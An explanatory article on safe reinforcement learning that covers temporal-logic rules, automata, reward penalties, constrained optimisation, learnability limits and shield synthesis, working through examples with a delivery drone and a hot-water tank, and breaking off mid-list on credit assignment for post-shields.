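# Logical constraints on reinforcement learning agents: guarantees, interpretability and failure under distribution shift

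## What does it mean to constrain a learning agent with logic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. It produced AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and engineers now apply it to driving, manufacturing and trading. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety. An agent tries harmful actions along with useful ones while it learns, and may keep choosing them after training. One remedy comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematically what a system can and cannot do. Engineers write safety rules in a logic, and a component called a shield lets the agent take only actions it has classified as safe. Shields began as an add-on for ordinary control systems, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues,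 2017) adapted them to agents that learn.

### An agent that learns by trying

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) explains the setting with a delivery drone. The city is a grid, and the drone's state is the cell it is in. At each step the drone chooses an action, which is to fly north, east, south or west. Wind makes the outcome uncertain. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into 5B, where there is a building. After each move the drone receives a reward, a number that is positive at the target, negative for a crash, and slightly negative for every step to discourage delay.

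This description is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states S with an initial state, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a neural network; it maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return adds up the rewards of a run:

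r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return.

The agent is not given P, so it has to learn what its actions do by taking them, including actions that look bad so far, since its estimates may be wrong. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the consequence in their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, with a small grid that has a cliff along one edge. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Q-learning correctly learns that the best path runs right along the edge, but the agent keeps falling because, one time in ten, it explores by picking one of the four directions at random. Each step along the edge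 therefore carries a 2.5% chance of a fall, which adds up to more than one in five over ten steps. Another algorithm, Sarsa, takes the random moves into account when it values a path, so it settles on a longer route away from the edge and falls less often.

An agent that falls in a simulated grid only loses points, but a drone that falls while learning over a real street can injure someone. The risk remains after training, because an agent that has stopped exploring still acts on what it learned, and nothing in the algorithm prevents it from learning dangerous moves.

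### From English rules to formulas

A state may hold dozens of numbers, but a safety rule usually concerns only one or two facts. The labelling function L extracts these facts by mapping each state to the set of basic statements, or atomic propositions, that are true in it. In the drone's grid, L(5B) = {collision}, while the label of an open-air cell is the empty set. A run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ … yields a sequence of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) …, called the trace. The logic can express only properties of the trace, which limits what a shield can guarantee. A shield can keep the agent out of every state labelled "collision", but, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

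Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) and adds operators for time:

- X φ, "next": φ holds one step later.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position. The order of operators matters. If b alternates between true and false forever, the trace satisfies GF b (b is true infinitely often) but violates FG b (from some point on, b is always true).

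Three rules show what the language can do. "Never collide" is

G ¬collision

"Once opened, the valve stays open for three seconds" is longer:

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

And "eventually reach the target" is simply

F target

The valve comes from an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, in which an agent learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank with as little energy as possible. The rule is there because rapid switching wears out the inflow valve. Each step lasts one second. The part of the formula before the arrow describes the moment of opening, when the valve is closed now and open at the next step. The part after the arrow requires the valve to stay open for the two steps after that, which makes three in all. The full specification, the formal statement of everything the agent must obey, combines this formula with a matching one for closing and two limits on the water level,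 G(level > 0) and G(level < 100).

Under the valve rule, whether the agent may close the valve now depends on when it opened it, which a snapshot of the tank does not show. Most methods for provably safe reinforcement learning judge an action by the current state alone, according to Alechina and Logan's lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*. Temporal logic can express rules that also depend on earlier states.

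### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

A collision happens at a definite moment, and so does closing a valve too early. But no finite stretch of the drone's flight can prove that it broke the rule F target, because it might still reach the target later.

Leslie Lamport described this distinction in 1977, in work on proving programs correct, and logicians have since made it exact. A bad prefix for a property is a finite sequence of labels whose every infinite continuation violates the property. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, base their whole verification method on this definition, because searching for a finite error is much simpler than searching for an infinite one. For the valve, the shortest bad prefix is "closed, open, closed", after which nothing the controller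 does can undo the violation.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the accepted definition of liveness: a property is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the given one. This safety property may admit extra runs, which violate the original property even though no finite part of them reveals the violation. The set of all runs except these extra ones is a liveness property, and its intersection with the safety property is the original property. For instance, "stay airborne until you reach the target" splits into "never touch down before the target" and "reach the target at some point".

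Many goals people have for machines sound like liveness properties but become safety properties once they have a deadline. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because 30 minutes of flight without arriving is a bad prefix. Adding a deadline is therefore a practical way to make a goal enforceable, although someone has to choose the deadline, and a tight one may rule out good flights.

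A formula is guaranteed to express a safety property if it uses only X and G, with "and" and "or", and negates only atomic propositions. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this grammar to define safety LTL. The restriction on negation is needed to exclude F, because F φ means the same as ¬G¬φ. The valve rule fits the grammar once one rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B" and moves the negation inwards to "closed" and "open".

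### The rule as an automaton

To notice a bad prefix one does not have to store the whole run. For every safety formula in LTL there is a deterministic finite automaton that recognises exactly its bad prefixes. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads the trace one label at a time; its present state and the new label fix its next state. For the valve rule five states are enough:

- Free, the start: no duty is pending. On "open" the automaton stays here; on "closed" it moves to Shut.
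- Shut: the valve is closed. On "closed" it stays; on "open" it moves to Open-1.
- Open-1: the valve has been open for one second. On "open" it moves to Open-2; on "closed" it moves to Broken.
- Open-2: the valve has been open for two seconds. On "open" it returns to Free, because the third second is now complete; on "closed" it moves to Broken.
- Broken: the rule has failed, and the automaton stays here whatever it reads.

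The sequence "closed, open, open, closed" leads from Free through Shut, Open-1 and Open-2 to Broken. With one more "open" before the last "closed", the run ends in Shut without breaking the rule. The rule requires no memory beyond the four working states. Adding the matching rule, that a valve once closed must stay closed for three seconds, splits Shut into three states in the same way.

Other rules need larger automata. A 30-minute deadline counted in seconds, for example, needs about 1,800 states. Kupferman and Vardi showed that in the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the length n of the formula, so its size can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. They also found that an automaton is good enough for nearly all purposes if it catches at least one bad prefix of every violation, even if not the earliest. For naturally written formulas, such an automaton avoids the second exponential.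 Not all formulas are naturally written. In G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), a single state without p is already a bad prefix, but only because q cannot be both true and false at the next step, so a reader who looks at the error alone would not see what went wrong.

### Joining the automaton to the environment

When the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, the agent may close the valve if the automaton is in state Free, but not if it is in Open-1. A policy that depends only on the tank's state cannot distinguish these cases. The product construction solves this by pairing each environment state s with an automaton state q. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading L(s′), and with probability zero otherwise. The result is again an MDP, so the usual learning algorithms still apply.

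What this buys is a drastic simplification. Call a pair bad if its automaton part is Broken. Then, for every policy,

probability of keeping the rule = 1 − probability of ever reaching a bad pair.

A rule about the whole history of a run has become a set of states to avoid. Goodall and colleagues give a small example with the rule G(a → X b), "whenever a holds, b must hold at the next step". The run starts in a state where a is true, so the automaton starts by requiring b at the next step. The only available action leads with probability 0.7 to a state where b holds, which meets the requirement, and with probability 0.3 to a state where b does not hold, which is a state to avoid. No policy can therefore keep the rule with probability above 0.7. They add that in a finite product some policy with no further memory is as safe as any policy can be, because the automaton state already holds the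 relevant part of the past.

The product registers a breach only when it happens, which is too late to prevent it. For example, a drone that the next gust could blow into a wall is not yet in a bad state. A shield therefore has to compute in advance which pairs still allow the agent to avoid the bad ones.

### Where the rule enters

A logical formula defines what counts as a violation, but how strictly it binds the agent depends on where engineers apply it. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish three places. The rule can be part of the reward, as a penalty that the agent weighs against other rewards. It can be a separate cost with a limit on its expected total, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. This limits the average cost over runs, so a single run can still exceed the limit. Or the rule can apply directly to actions, blocking any action classified as unsafe before it reaches the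 environment. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, make a coarser distinction between methods that change the objective the agent learns to pursue and methods that override its actions.

Using logic and blocking actions are separate choices. A designer can translate an LTL formula into rewards without blocking any actions, or block actions with a hand-written list that uses no logic. Combining logic with blocking makes a proof possible. The problem is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy the rule φ with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε = 0, the constraint is hard and a violation has probability zero. A small positive ε allows a bounded risk of violation, which is often the best that can be guaranteed for a drone in real wind.

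Any such proof applies to a model of the environment, which somebody has to supply. The value of logical constraints therefore depends on the answers to three questions. What exactly do they guarantee, and under which assumptions about the model, the labels and the sensors? Do they help people understand an agent whose policy is still a neural network, or only the constraints placed on it? And how much of the guarantee still holds when the wind, the valve or the other traffic behaves in ways the model does not cover?

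## Why not write the rule into the reward?

The most direct way to keep an agent from crashing is to subtract reward when it crashes. This needs no model of the environment and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. But the agent maximises its expected return, so it will still take a risk if the gain outweighs the penalty on average. Researchers have refined the idea by limiting the average penalty for violations, or by using an automaton to compute the reward from a logical formula.

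### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a shortcut gains the delivery drone 10 units of reward and ends in a crash 1% of the time. With a crash penalty of K, taking the shortcut changes the expected return by

10 − 0.01 × K

so K must exceed 1,000 to deter the agent. At K = 500 the shortcut still gains 5 units on average, and a perfectly trained agent takes it every time. To choose K, someone has to know the crash rate. If the drone in fact crashes only once in 1,000 attempts, the penalty has to exceed 10,000, and a designer who settled on 2,000 has deterred nothing.

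Published reward functions have been badly wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared two trips under reward functions from research on self-driving cars. In one trip the car drives well and then crashes halfway; in the other it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions for which the comparison could be calculated, seven scored the crash higher. The study also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better than driving. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving still scored better for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager, on the study's rough estimate. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where tolerating crashes hardly matters.) All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

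*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that any large enough penalty for breaking the rule yields controllers that are safe and the best among the safe ones. In practice, an agent that still drives badly under such a penalty may correctly learn that driving is not worth the risk, and then it stays parked and never improves.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that is sure to suffice. They consider tasks in which every episode ends in either a goal or an unsafe state. The reward for ending in an unsafe state should then lie just below

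(R_min − R_max) × D / C

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C measures how much control the agent has. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as outcomes come to depend entirely on chance. If each step earns between −1 and 0, D is 50 and C is 0.1, the penalty is 500. Even with this penalty, "safe" only means that the agent minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending.

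Computing D and C exactly requires knowing how every policy behaves, which a learning agent doesn't. The practical algorithm therefore estimates the penalty from the values the agent has learned so far. In a random environment, it raises the estimate as the agent enters unsafe states, so the agent finds the right penalty partly by incurring it. Larger penalties also lengthened training in a small grid with lava.

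### A limit on the average cost

In a constrained MDP, where each step yields a cost c as well as a reward r, the problem is to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value. The designer now chooses the limit d, for example one crash per 1,000 trips, which is easier to discuss than a penalty of 1,000 units. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. If the model is known and small, linear programming solves the problem exactly, but according to Goodall and colleagues it becomes intractable somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states.

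For larger problems the usual approach is Lagrangian training. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected cost. The algorithm works with

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with λ held fixed, using any reinforcement learning algorithm. Then it adjusts λ, raising it if the measured cost is above d and lowering it, though never below zero, if the cost is under d. So λ is a penalty that corrects itself.

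In the shortcut example, suppose the agent never crashes on the long route and the limit is one crash per 1,000 trips. The best policy then takes the shortcut on one trip in ten, which meets the limit exactly, and the matching value of λ is 1,000. The algorithm can find the figure from the first calculation without being told the crash rate, but it does so by observing crashes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may violate the constraint while λ is still adapting. Goodall and colleagues add that training is sensitive to the starting value of λ and the size of its adjustments, and that the policy often swings back and forth across the limit.

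Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit as well. Their algorithm, CPO, uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of similar policies. It then picks the one with the best predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d. Because the predictions are reliable only near the current policy, CPO also caps the average difference between the old and new action probabilities at a small number δ. The authors prove that the new policy satisfies

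J_C ≤ d + √(2δ) × γα / (1 − γ)²

where α is the largest change in expected cost, in any one state, from choosing the action by the new policy instead of the old. The guarantee is real but loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the overshoot it allows is 1,400 times α. It also assumes that the algorithm knows the relevant expected costs, when in practice it estimates them from samples. Tanmay Ambadkar, a doctoral researcher at Pennsylvania State University, describes a harsher test in AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026). The episode ends at the first violation, and the agent gets no other safety signal. CPO and two other constrained methods failed completely.

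Even a policy that meets the limit can occasionally behave terribly. If the limit is an average of one violation per episode, without discounting, an agent that completes 19 episodes without a violation and commits 20 in the twentieth meets it exactly. Discounting also lets a policy comply by postponing its violations. At γ = 0.9, a violation at step 50 counts for only about half a percent as much as one at step 0.

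One can constrain the bad episodes directly. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, require that the total cost exceed a threshold ℓ with probability at most ε. Since rare events are hard to estimate from samples, they use an inequality that needs only the mean μ and the variance σ² of the total cost. The requirement holds if μ is below ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

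For the agent with one disastrous episode in 20, μ is 1 and σ² is 19. Suppose the designer tolerates more than five violations in at most 1% of episodes. The left side is then 99 × 19 = 1,881 and the right side is 16, so the policy fails the test even though it meets the average limit. In three simulated environments, this was the only method tested that reliably kept to such a limit during training. However, it also rules out some acceptable policies. Up to 1% of episodes may still have more than five violations, and the method doesn't limit how bad those episodes are.

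### Rewards computed from a formula

A logical formula can determine which events earn a reward or a cost. In *System III*, Barez, Hasanbeig and Abate (2023) write the rule in first-order logic, for instance "the distance to every hazard is at least b". A neural network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the predicted state satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. On simulated robots the rule held 95% of the time, against 83% for two Lagrangian methods and 16% and 42% for two algorithms without constraints. These figures are averages over three random seeds, and no proof supports them. The robot experiments also left out the environment's own reward, so they do not show how well the rule holds when it conflicts with the task.

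System III checks one state at a time, but rules about sequences need an automaton. A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite automaton with a reward attached to each transition. For "collect a parcel, then deliver it", the machine moves from its first state to its second when the drone picks up the parcel, which earns 1 unit. It moves to its third state when the drone delivers the parcel, which earns 10. The agent learns on pairs of environment state and machine state, as in the product construction.

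The intermediate reward gives the agent something to learn from long before its first successful delivery, but it can also make never delivering the more rewarding choice. Suppose that putting the parcel down returns the machine to its first state. If the destination is 20 steps away and γ is 0.9, picking up the parcel and delivering it is worth about 2.2 units. Picking it up and putting it down forever, at two steps a cycle, is worth about 5.3. Goodall and colleagues identify such looping and partial completion as typical weaknesses of rewards built on automata.

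Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, who began publishing on "logically-constrained reinforcement learning" in 2018, start from a full LTL formula. They use a Büchi automaton because the finite automata that detect bad prefixes cannot handle a rule such as "visit the charger infinitely often". A Büchi automaton accepts any infinite run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The algorithm tracks the automaton's state while the agent explores, so it does not need the environment's transition probabilities. The agent earns a positive reward for reaching an accepting state. If the formula requires several recurring visits, say to the charger and to the depot, the algorithm rewards only the visits not yet made in the current round and starts a new round once the agent has made them all.

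The aim is a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability, but discounted reward also depends on how soon the reward arrives. For example, one route might reach the target in 2 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, while another always reaches it in 50 steps. The slow route is better under the formula F target. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, however, the fast route is worth 0.73 and the slow one 0.005. Raising γ to 0.999 changes the values to 0.90 and 0.95, which ranks the routes correctly. But if the slow route took 500 steps, even γ = 0.999 would be too low to rank it first.

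*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) finds this pattern throughout the literature on learning from LTL. The methods add settings such as a discount factor and come with a proof that the best policy for the reward becomes the best policy for the formula as those settings approach a limit. No training run reaches the limit, and how close the settings must get to it depends on the environment.

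### No number of samples is always enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a better reward scheme cannot close this gap. They use a standard criterion, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which an algorithm meets if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, it returns a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them.

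The proof rests on a pair of environments, which one can picture as a room with two buttons. One button opens the way to the target and the other drops the agent into a trap for good. Each works only with probability p per press; otherwise nothing happens. In the second environment the buttons are swapped. An agent that keeps pressing the right button reaches the target with probability 1, and an agent that keeps pressing the wrong one never does. Until a press has an effect, the two rooms look identical and the agent can only guess. After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened yet is (1 − p)^N, so an algorithm that succeeds in both rooms needs at least

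N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 90% confidence that is about 1,600 presses at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N works for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this example, and the number of samples they needed climbed steeply as p fell.

The rule "never enter the trap" fails in the same two rooms, so restricting formulas to safety properties does not solve the problem. Only finitary formulas avoid it. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps H is enough to settle whether a run satisfies it, as with "reach the target within 100 steps" or "do not crash in the next 1,000 steps". The horizon helps because a very rare transition, which would eventually happen and determine the outcome if there were no deadline, has little effect within H steps. If p is one in a million and the agent has 100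 presses, choosing the wrong button changes its chance of success by at most 0.0001. If p is large enough to matter, the agent soon sees a button work.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all environments. An agent's record over any number of training runs therefore cannot show that it behaves near-optimally under a rule that has no deadline, unless more is known about the environment. The theorem does not imply that agents usually fail to learn such formulas, and it does not apply to methods that receive a model in advance, such as shields.

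Recent work asks what that something has to be. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study goals of the form "visit these states infinitely often" and assume that the learner can query a simulator for any state and action. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

1/p + B/ε²

samples for each pair of state and action. Here p is a known lower bound on certain transition probabilities, and B bounds the time before the agent settles into the states it will keep revisiting. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term. Knowing p is thus the price of the guarantee.

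Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do not need this knowledge, but they give no bound on how long learning takes. Their algorithm runs in stages, and in stage k it uses 1/2ᵏ as its guess for the smallest transition probability, its tolerance and its permitted failure probability. If the true minimum is 0.001, the guess is low enough for the PAC guarantee to hold from stage 10 onwards. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The tolerance also eventually drops below the gap between the best policy and the next best, so that any policy within the tolerance is optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies from some stage on. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because nobody can tell from the data when the algorithm has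 reached that stage. The result covers goals of reaching a target, and known constructions reduce other LTL goals to this kind.

A third line of work leaves these limits in place and aims to speed up learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) argues that earlier automaton rewards are often too inflexible to encourage exploration, and reports that a more adjustable scheme needed fewer samples on several common test problems.

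### What soft methods do well

Despite these gaps, penalties and cost limits are often the only option at the start of a project, because the agent can learn from experience without a model of the dynamics. According to Ambadkar, much of the work that combines formal methods with reinforcement learning assumes access to the transition function and fewer than ten state dimensions. By contrast, CPO was already training neural networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated walking robots in 2017, and Lagrangian training works with almost any learning algorithm. However, the cost limit applies to the training conditions and may not hold under others, such as for patients unlike those in the data.

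Soft methods also cope with rules that conflict. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a car's lane, and its rules forbid both crossing the solid line and stopping on the road. If both rules are hard, no permitted action is left. If each violation carries a penalty instead, the agent can learn to cross the line when the other lane is empty. Some trade-offs are a normal part of the task. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, a robot should keep servicing a set of locations while returning to its charger with at least a given probability. Ambadkar's approach gives each objective a separate reward and lets the user state a preference among them after training, so one policy can be used for several different trade-offs.

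A designer can therefore leave comfort, energy and punctuality to the reward and reserve strict enforcement for the few events that must never happen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly advises that, in physical systems, Lagrangian training is useful for controlling expected costs but often needs separate safeguards during training and in use.

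## How does a shield ensure that a rule is never broken?

A shield has to intervene while the agent can still avoid breaking the rule. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, it has to slow a car down long before the car reaches a cliff. To find the actions that the shield must block, the designer uses game theory, treating the environment as the agent's opponent and computing in advance the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

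### A game against the environment

The construction starts from two automata. The safety automaton keeps track of the rule, as the five-state automaton did for the valve. The safety abstraction lists how the environment may respond to each action and omits everything irrelevant to the rule. For the 100-litre hot-water tank, it needs only the flow rates, which are 0 to 1 litre per second out and 1 to 2 litres per second in while the valve is open. It divides the water level into 100 one-litre bands and records which bands can follow which. It contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater, whose energy use the agent has to learn.

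The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows every sequence of labels and actions that can occur in the real environment. It may also allow sequences that cannot occur. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre, for example, the abstraction is still conservative but more pessimistic than necessary.

From these two automata, the designer computes the shield in four steps.

1. Combine the automata. Each state of the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction. For the tank, six automaton states and 100 bands give 600 pairs. One extra state stands for every breach of the rule and another for all behaviour that the abstraction excludes, so the game has 602 states.
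2. Let the two sides take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment answers with any next label that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken.
3. Work backwards from defeat. Begin with the set of unsafe states, in which the agent has already lost. Add every state in which the environment has, for each of the agent's actions, an answer that leads into the set. Repeat until a round adds nothing. The states added in this way are dangerous, and those that remain outside the set form the winning region.
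4. Read off the permitted actions. In each state of the winning region, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent inside the region, whatever the environment answers.

Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, since otherwise step 3 would have added it to the dangerous states. The computation ends because there are only finitely many states to add, and it takes time proportional to the size of the game.

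The game treats a rare event like a common one. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues replace the probability of a gust with a free choice by the environment. The shield therefore forbids flying north from cell 4A even if the wind carries the drone into the building only once in a million flights.

### A tank with nine levels

The whole computation for a smaller tank is short enough to follow by hand. The water must stay at levels 1 to 9. Each second, the level changes by 0, +1 or +2 if the valve is open, and by −1 or 0 if it is closed.

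With no further rule, the agent may have the valve open at levels 1 to 7, because 7 + 2 = 9, and closed at levels 2 to 9, because 2 − 1 = 1. It must open the valve at level 1 and close it at levels 8 and 9, but can do either at levels 2 to 7, so no level is dangerous.

Now suppose that the valve must hold each new setting for three seconds. Opening it at level 7 is safe for the first second, because the level reaches 9 at most. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level could rise to 13. A shield that checked only one second ahead would permit the move and then have no way to prevent that rise.

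The game therefore tracks the hold with the valve automaton's states Open-1 and Open-2, their counterparts Shut-1 and Shut-2, and the states Open-free and Shut-free for when the hold is over. Six valve states and nine levels give 54 combinations. The backward computation runs as follows:

- Round 1 adds six dangerous states. In Open-1 and Open-2 at levels 8 and 9, the water can rise above 9 in the next second. In Shut-1 and Shut-2 at level 1, it can fall to 0.
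- Round 2 adds three more. From Open-1 at levels 6 and 7, the tank can reach Open-2 at level 8 or 9. From Shut-1 at level 2, it can reach Shut-2 at level 1.
- Round 3 adds nothing, so the computation stops.

Nine states are dangerous and the other 45 form the winning region. Opening the valve at level L leads to Open-1 at a level of up to L + 2. The highest winning level in Open-1 is 5, so the agent may open the valve only at level 3 or below. Closing the valve leads to Shut-1 at a level as low as L − 1. The lowest winning level in Shut-1 is 3, so the agent may close the valve only at level 4 or above. Adding up the changes over three seconds gives the same limits, since the level can rise by at most 6 after opening, from 3 to 9, and fall by at most 3 after closing, from 4 to 1.

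| Valve | Levels at which it may keep its setting | Levels at which it may switch |
|---|---|---|
| Open-free | 1 to 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Shut-free | 2 to 9 | 1 to 3 |

Each row covers all nine levels, so the agent always has a permitted action. An open valve must stay open at levels 1 to 3 and close at levels 8 and 9. A shut valve must open at level 1 and stay shut from level 4 upwards. During a hold, the agent may only wait, and the limits on switching ensure that waiting is safe.

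This leaves the agent a choice in only six of the 18 states in which no hold is running. The 100-litre tank has the same flows, so its safety margins are no wider and take up a much smaller part of the tank. The shield forbids opening the valve when the water is above level 93 and keeps it open until the water reaches level 4. The agent is free to choose at most of the levels in between, and can look for those at which the heater uses the least energy.

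### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and never runs out of permitted actions. The run begins in the winning region, and every permitted action keeps it there for every environment response that the abstraction allows. Because the abstraction is conservative, these responses include everything the real environment can do. The run therefore never leaves the region, which contains no breach of the rule. The proof does not depend on the reward, the learning algorithm or the stage of training, so an untrained network that acts at random obeys the rule as reliably as a trained one.

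The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The rule is a safety property, and the environment can be modelled as an MDP.
- The designer has a finite abstraction that allows everything the environment can do.
- The shield receives correct labels in time for each decision.
- Every action goes through the shield, both during training and afterwards.
- The run starts in the winning region.

Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly assume the MDP and the abstraction, while the other conditions follow from how they define the shield and the game. The abstraction is the hardest to supply. In the abstract of a lecture for the programming conference ECOOP (2026), Könighofer calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding.

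If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the agent counts as having won. A paradise state has no losing moves, so the shield permits every action and in practice no longer provides protection. This could happen with a tank whose inflow has increased since someone built the model.

A second proof shows that, given the abstraction, the shield interferes as little as possible. For any action it blocks, there is an environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far in which taking the action would create a risk of a breach that no later behaviour could remove. A more lenient shield therefore could not guarantee that the rule is never broken. However, the shield may block actions that are safe in the real environment. If the open valve in the nine-level tank never actually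 adds more than one level per second, opening it at level 6 would be safe, but the shield still forbids it because the abstraction allows for a rise of two.

### From factories and circuits to learning agents

Engineers were restricting machines in this way long before they applied the idea to learning. *Supervisory control theory*, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, deals with systems that run as a series of separate events, such as production lines. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) models such a system as a generator of event sequences. A second automaton, the supervisor, tracks the events and disables some of those that could come next. It can disable controllable events, such as the start of a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The supervisor corresponds to the shield, and the uncontrollable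 events to the environment's moves in the game.

The main result of supervisory control theory was that, if the supervisor sees every event, there is always a single most permissive way to keep the system within its specification. The shield's minimal interference is the same idea. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that the first reactions to the theory ranged from indifference to hostility, and that one anonymous reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

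Unlike a shield, a supervisor usually also has to keep the system nonblocking. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) defines a supervised system as nonblocking if it can reach a marked state, such as a completed task, from every state it can get into. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees only that there is always a next action, so it could let a drone fly into a courtyard where the drone can circle safely forever but has no safe route to the target.

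Computer scientists developed similar methods through reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs systems from logical specifications. According to *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020), researchers in the two fields had largely lost touch and were only beginning to reconnect.

The word "shield" comes from the second tradition. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) aimed to protect hardware designs too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. The full controller may depend on sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, but a shield for these three rules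 needs only three working states. The paper's tool computed this shield in a fraction of a second.

A circuit receives no signal that the shield has changed its output, so after a correction the shield cannot determine which state the circuit's next outputs are based on. Bloem and colleagues solved this by tracking all the possible states in parallel, which can take time exponential in the size of the specification. A reinforcement learning agent observes the state that results from the corrected action, so its shield does not need this tracking. Unlike the hardware version, it uses the abstraction of the environment.

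### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both in their 2017 preprint, but only the post-shield in the version published in 2018. Both kinds permit the same actions and give the same guarantee, but they differ in what the agent learns.

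With a pre-shield, the agent makes the final choice and receives the reward for the action it chose. The learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues describe this as simple for common algorithms such as deep Q-learning, because versions that accept such a list already exist. It can be difficult for other algorithms. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

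The drawback of a post-shield is that it complicates credit assignment, the task of working out which action earned which reward. Suppose the nine-level tank is at level 6 with the valve shut. The agent chooses to open it, and the shield keeps it shut. The reward that follows tells the agent how good it is to keep the valve shut, so the learning algorithm should credit it to that action. It also has to decide what to record for the action that the shield rejected. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

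- Record a penalty. The agent then learns to avoid the rejected action without ever having carried it out.
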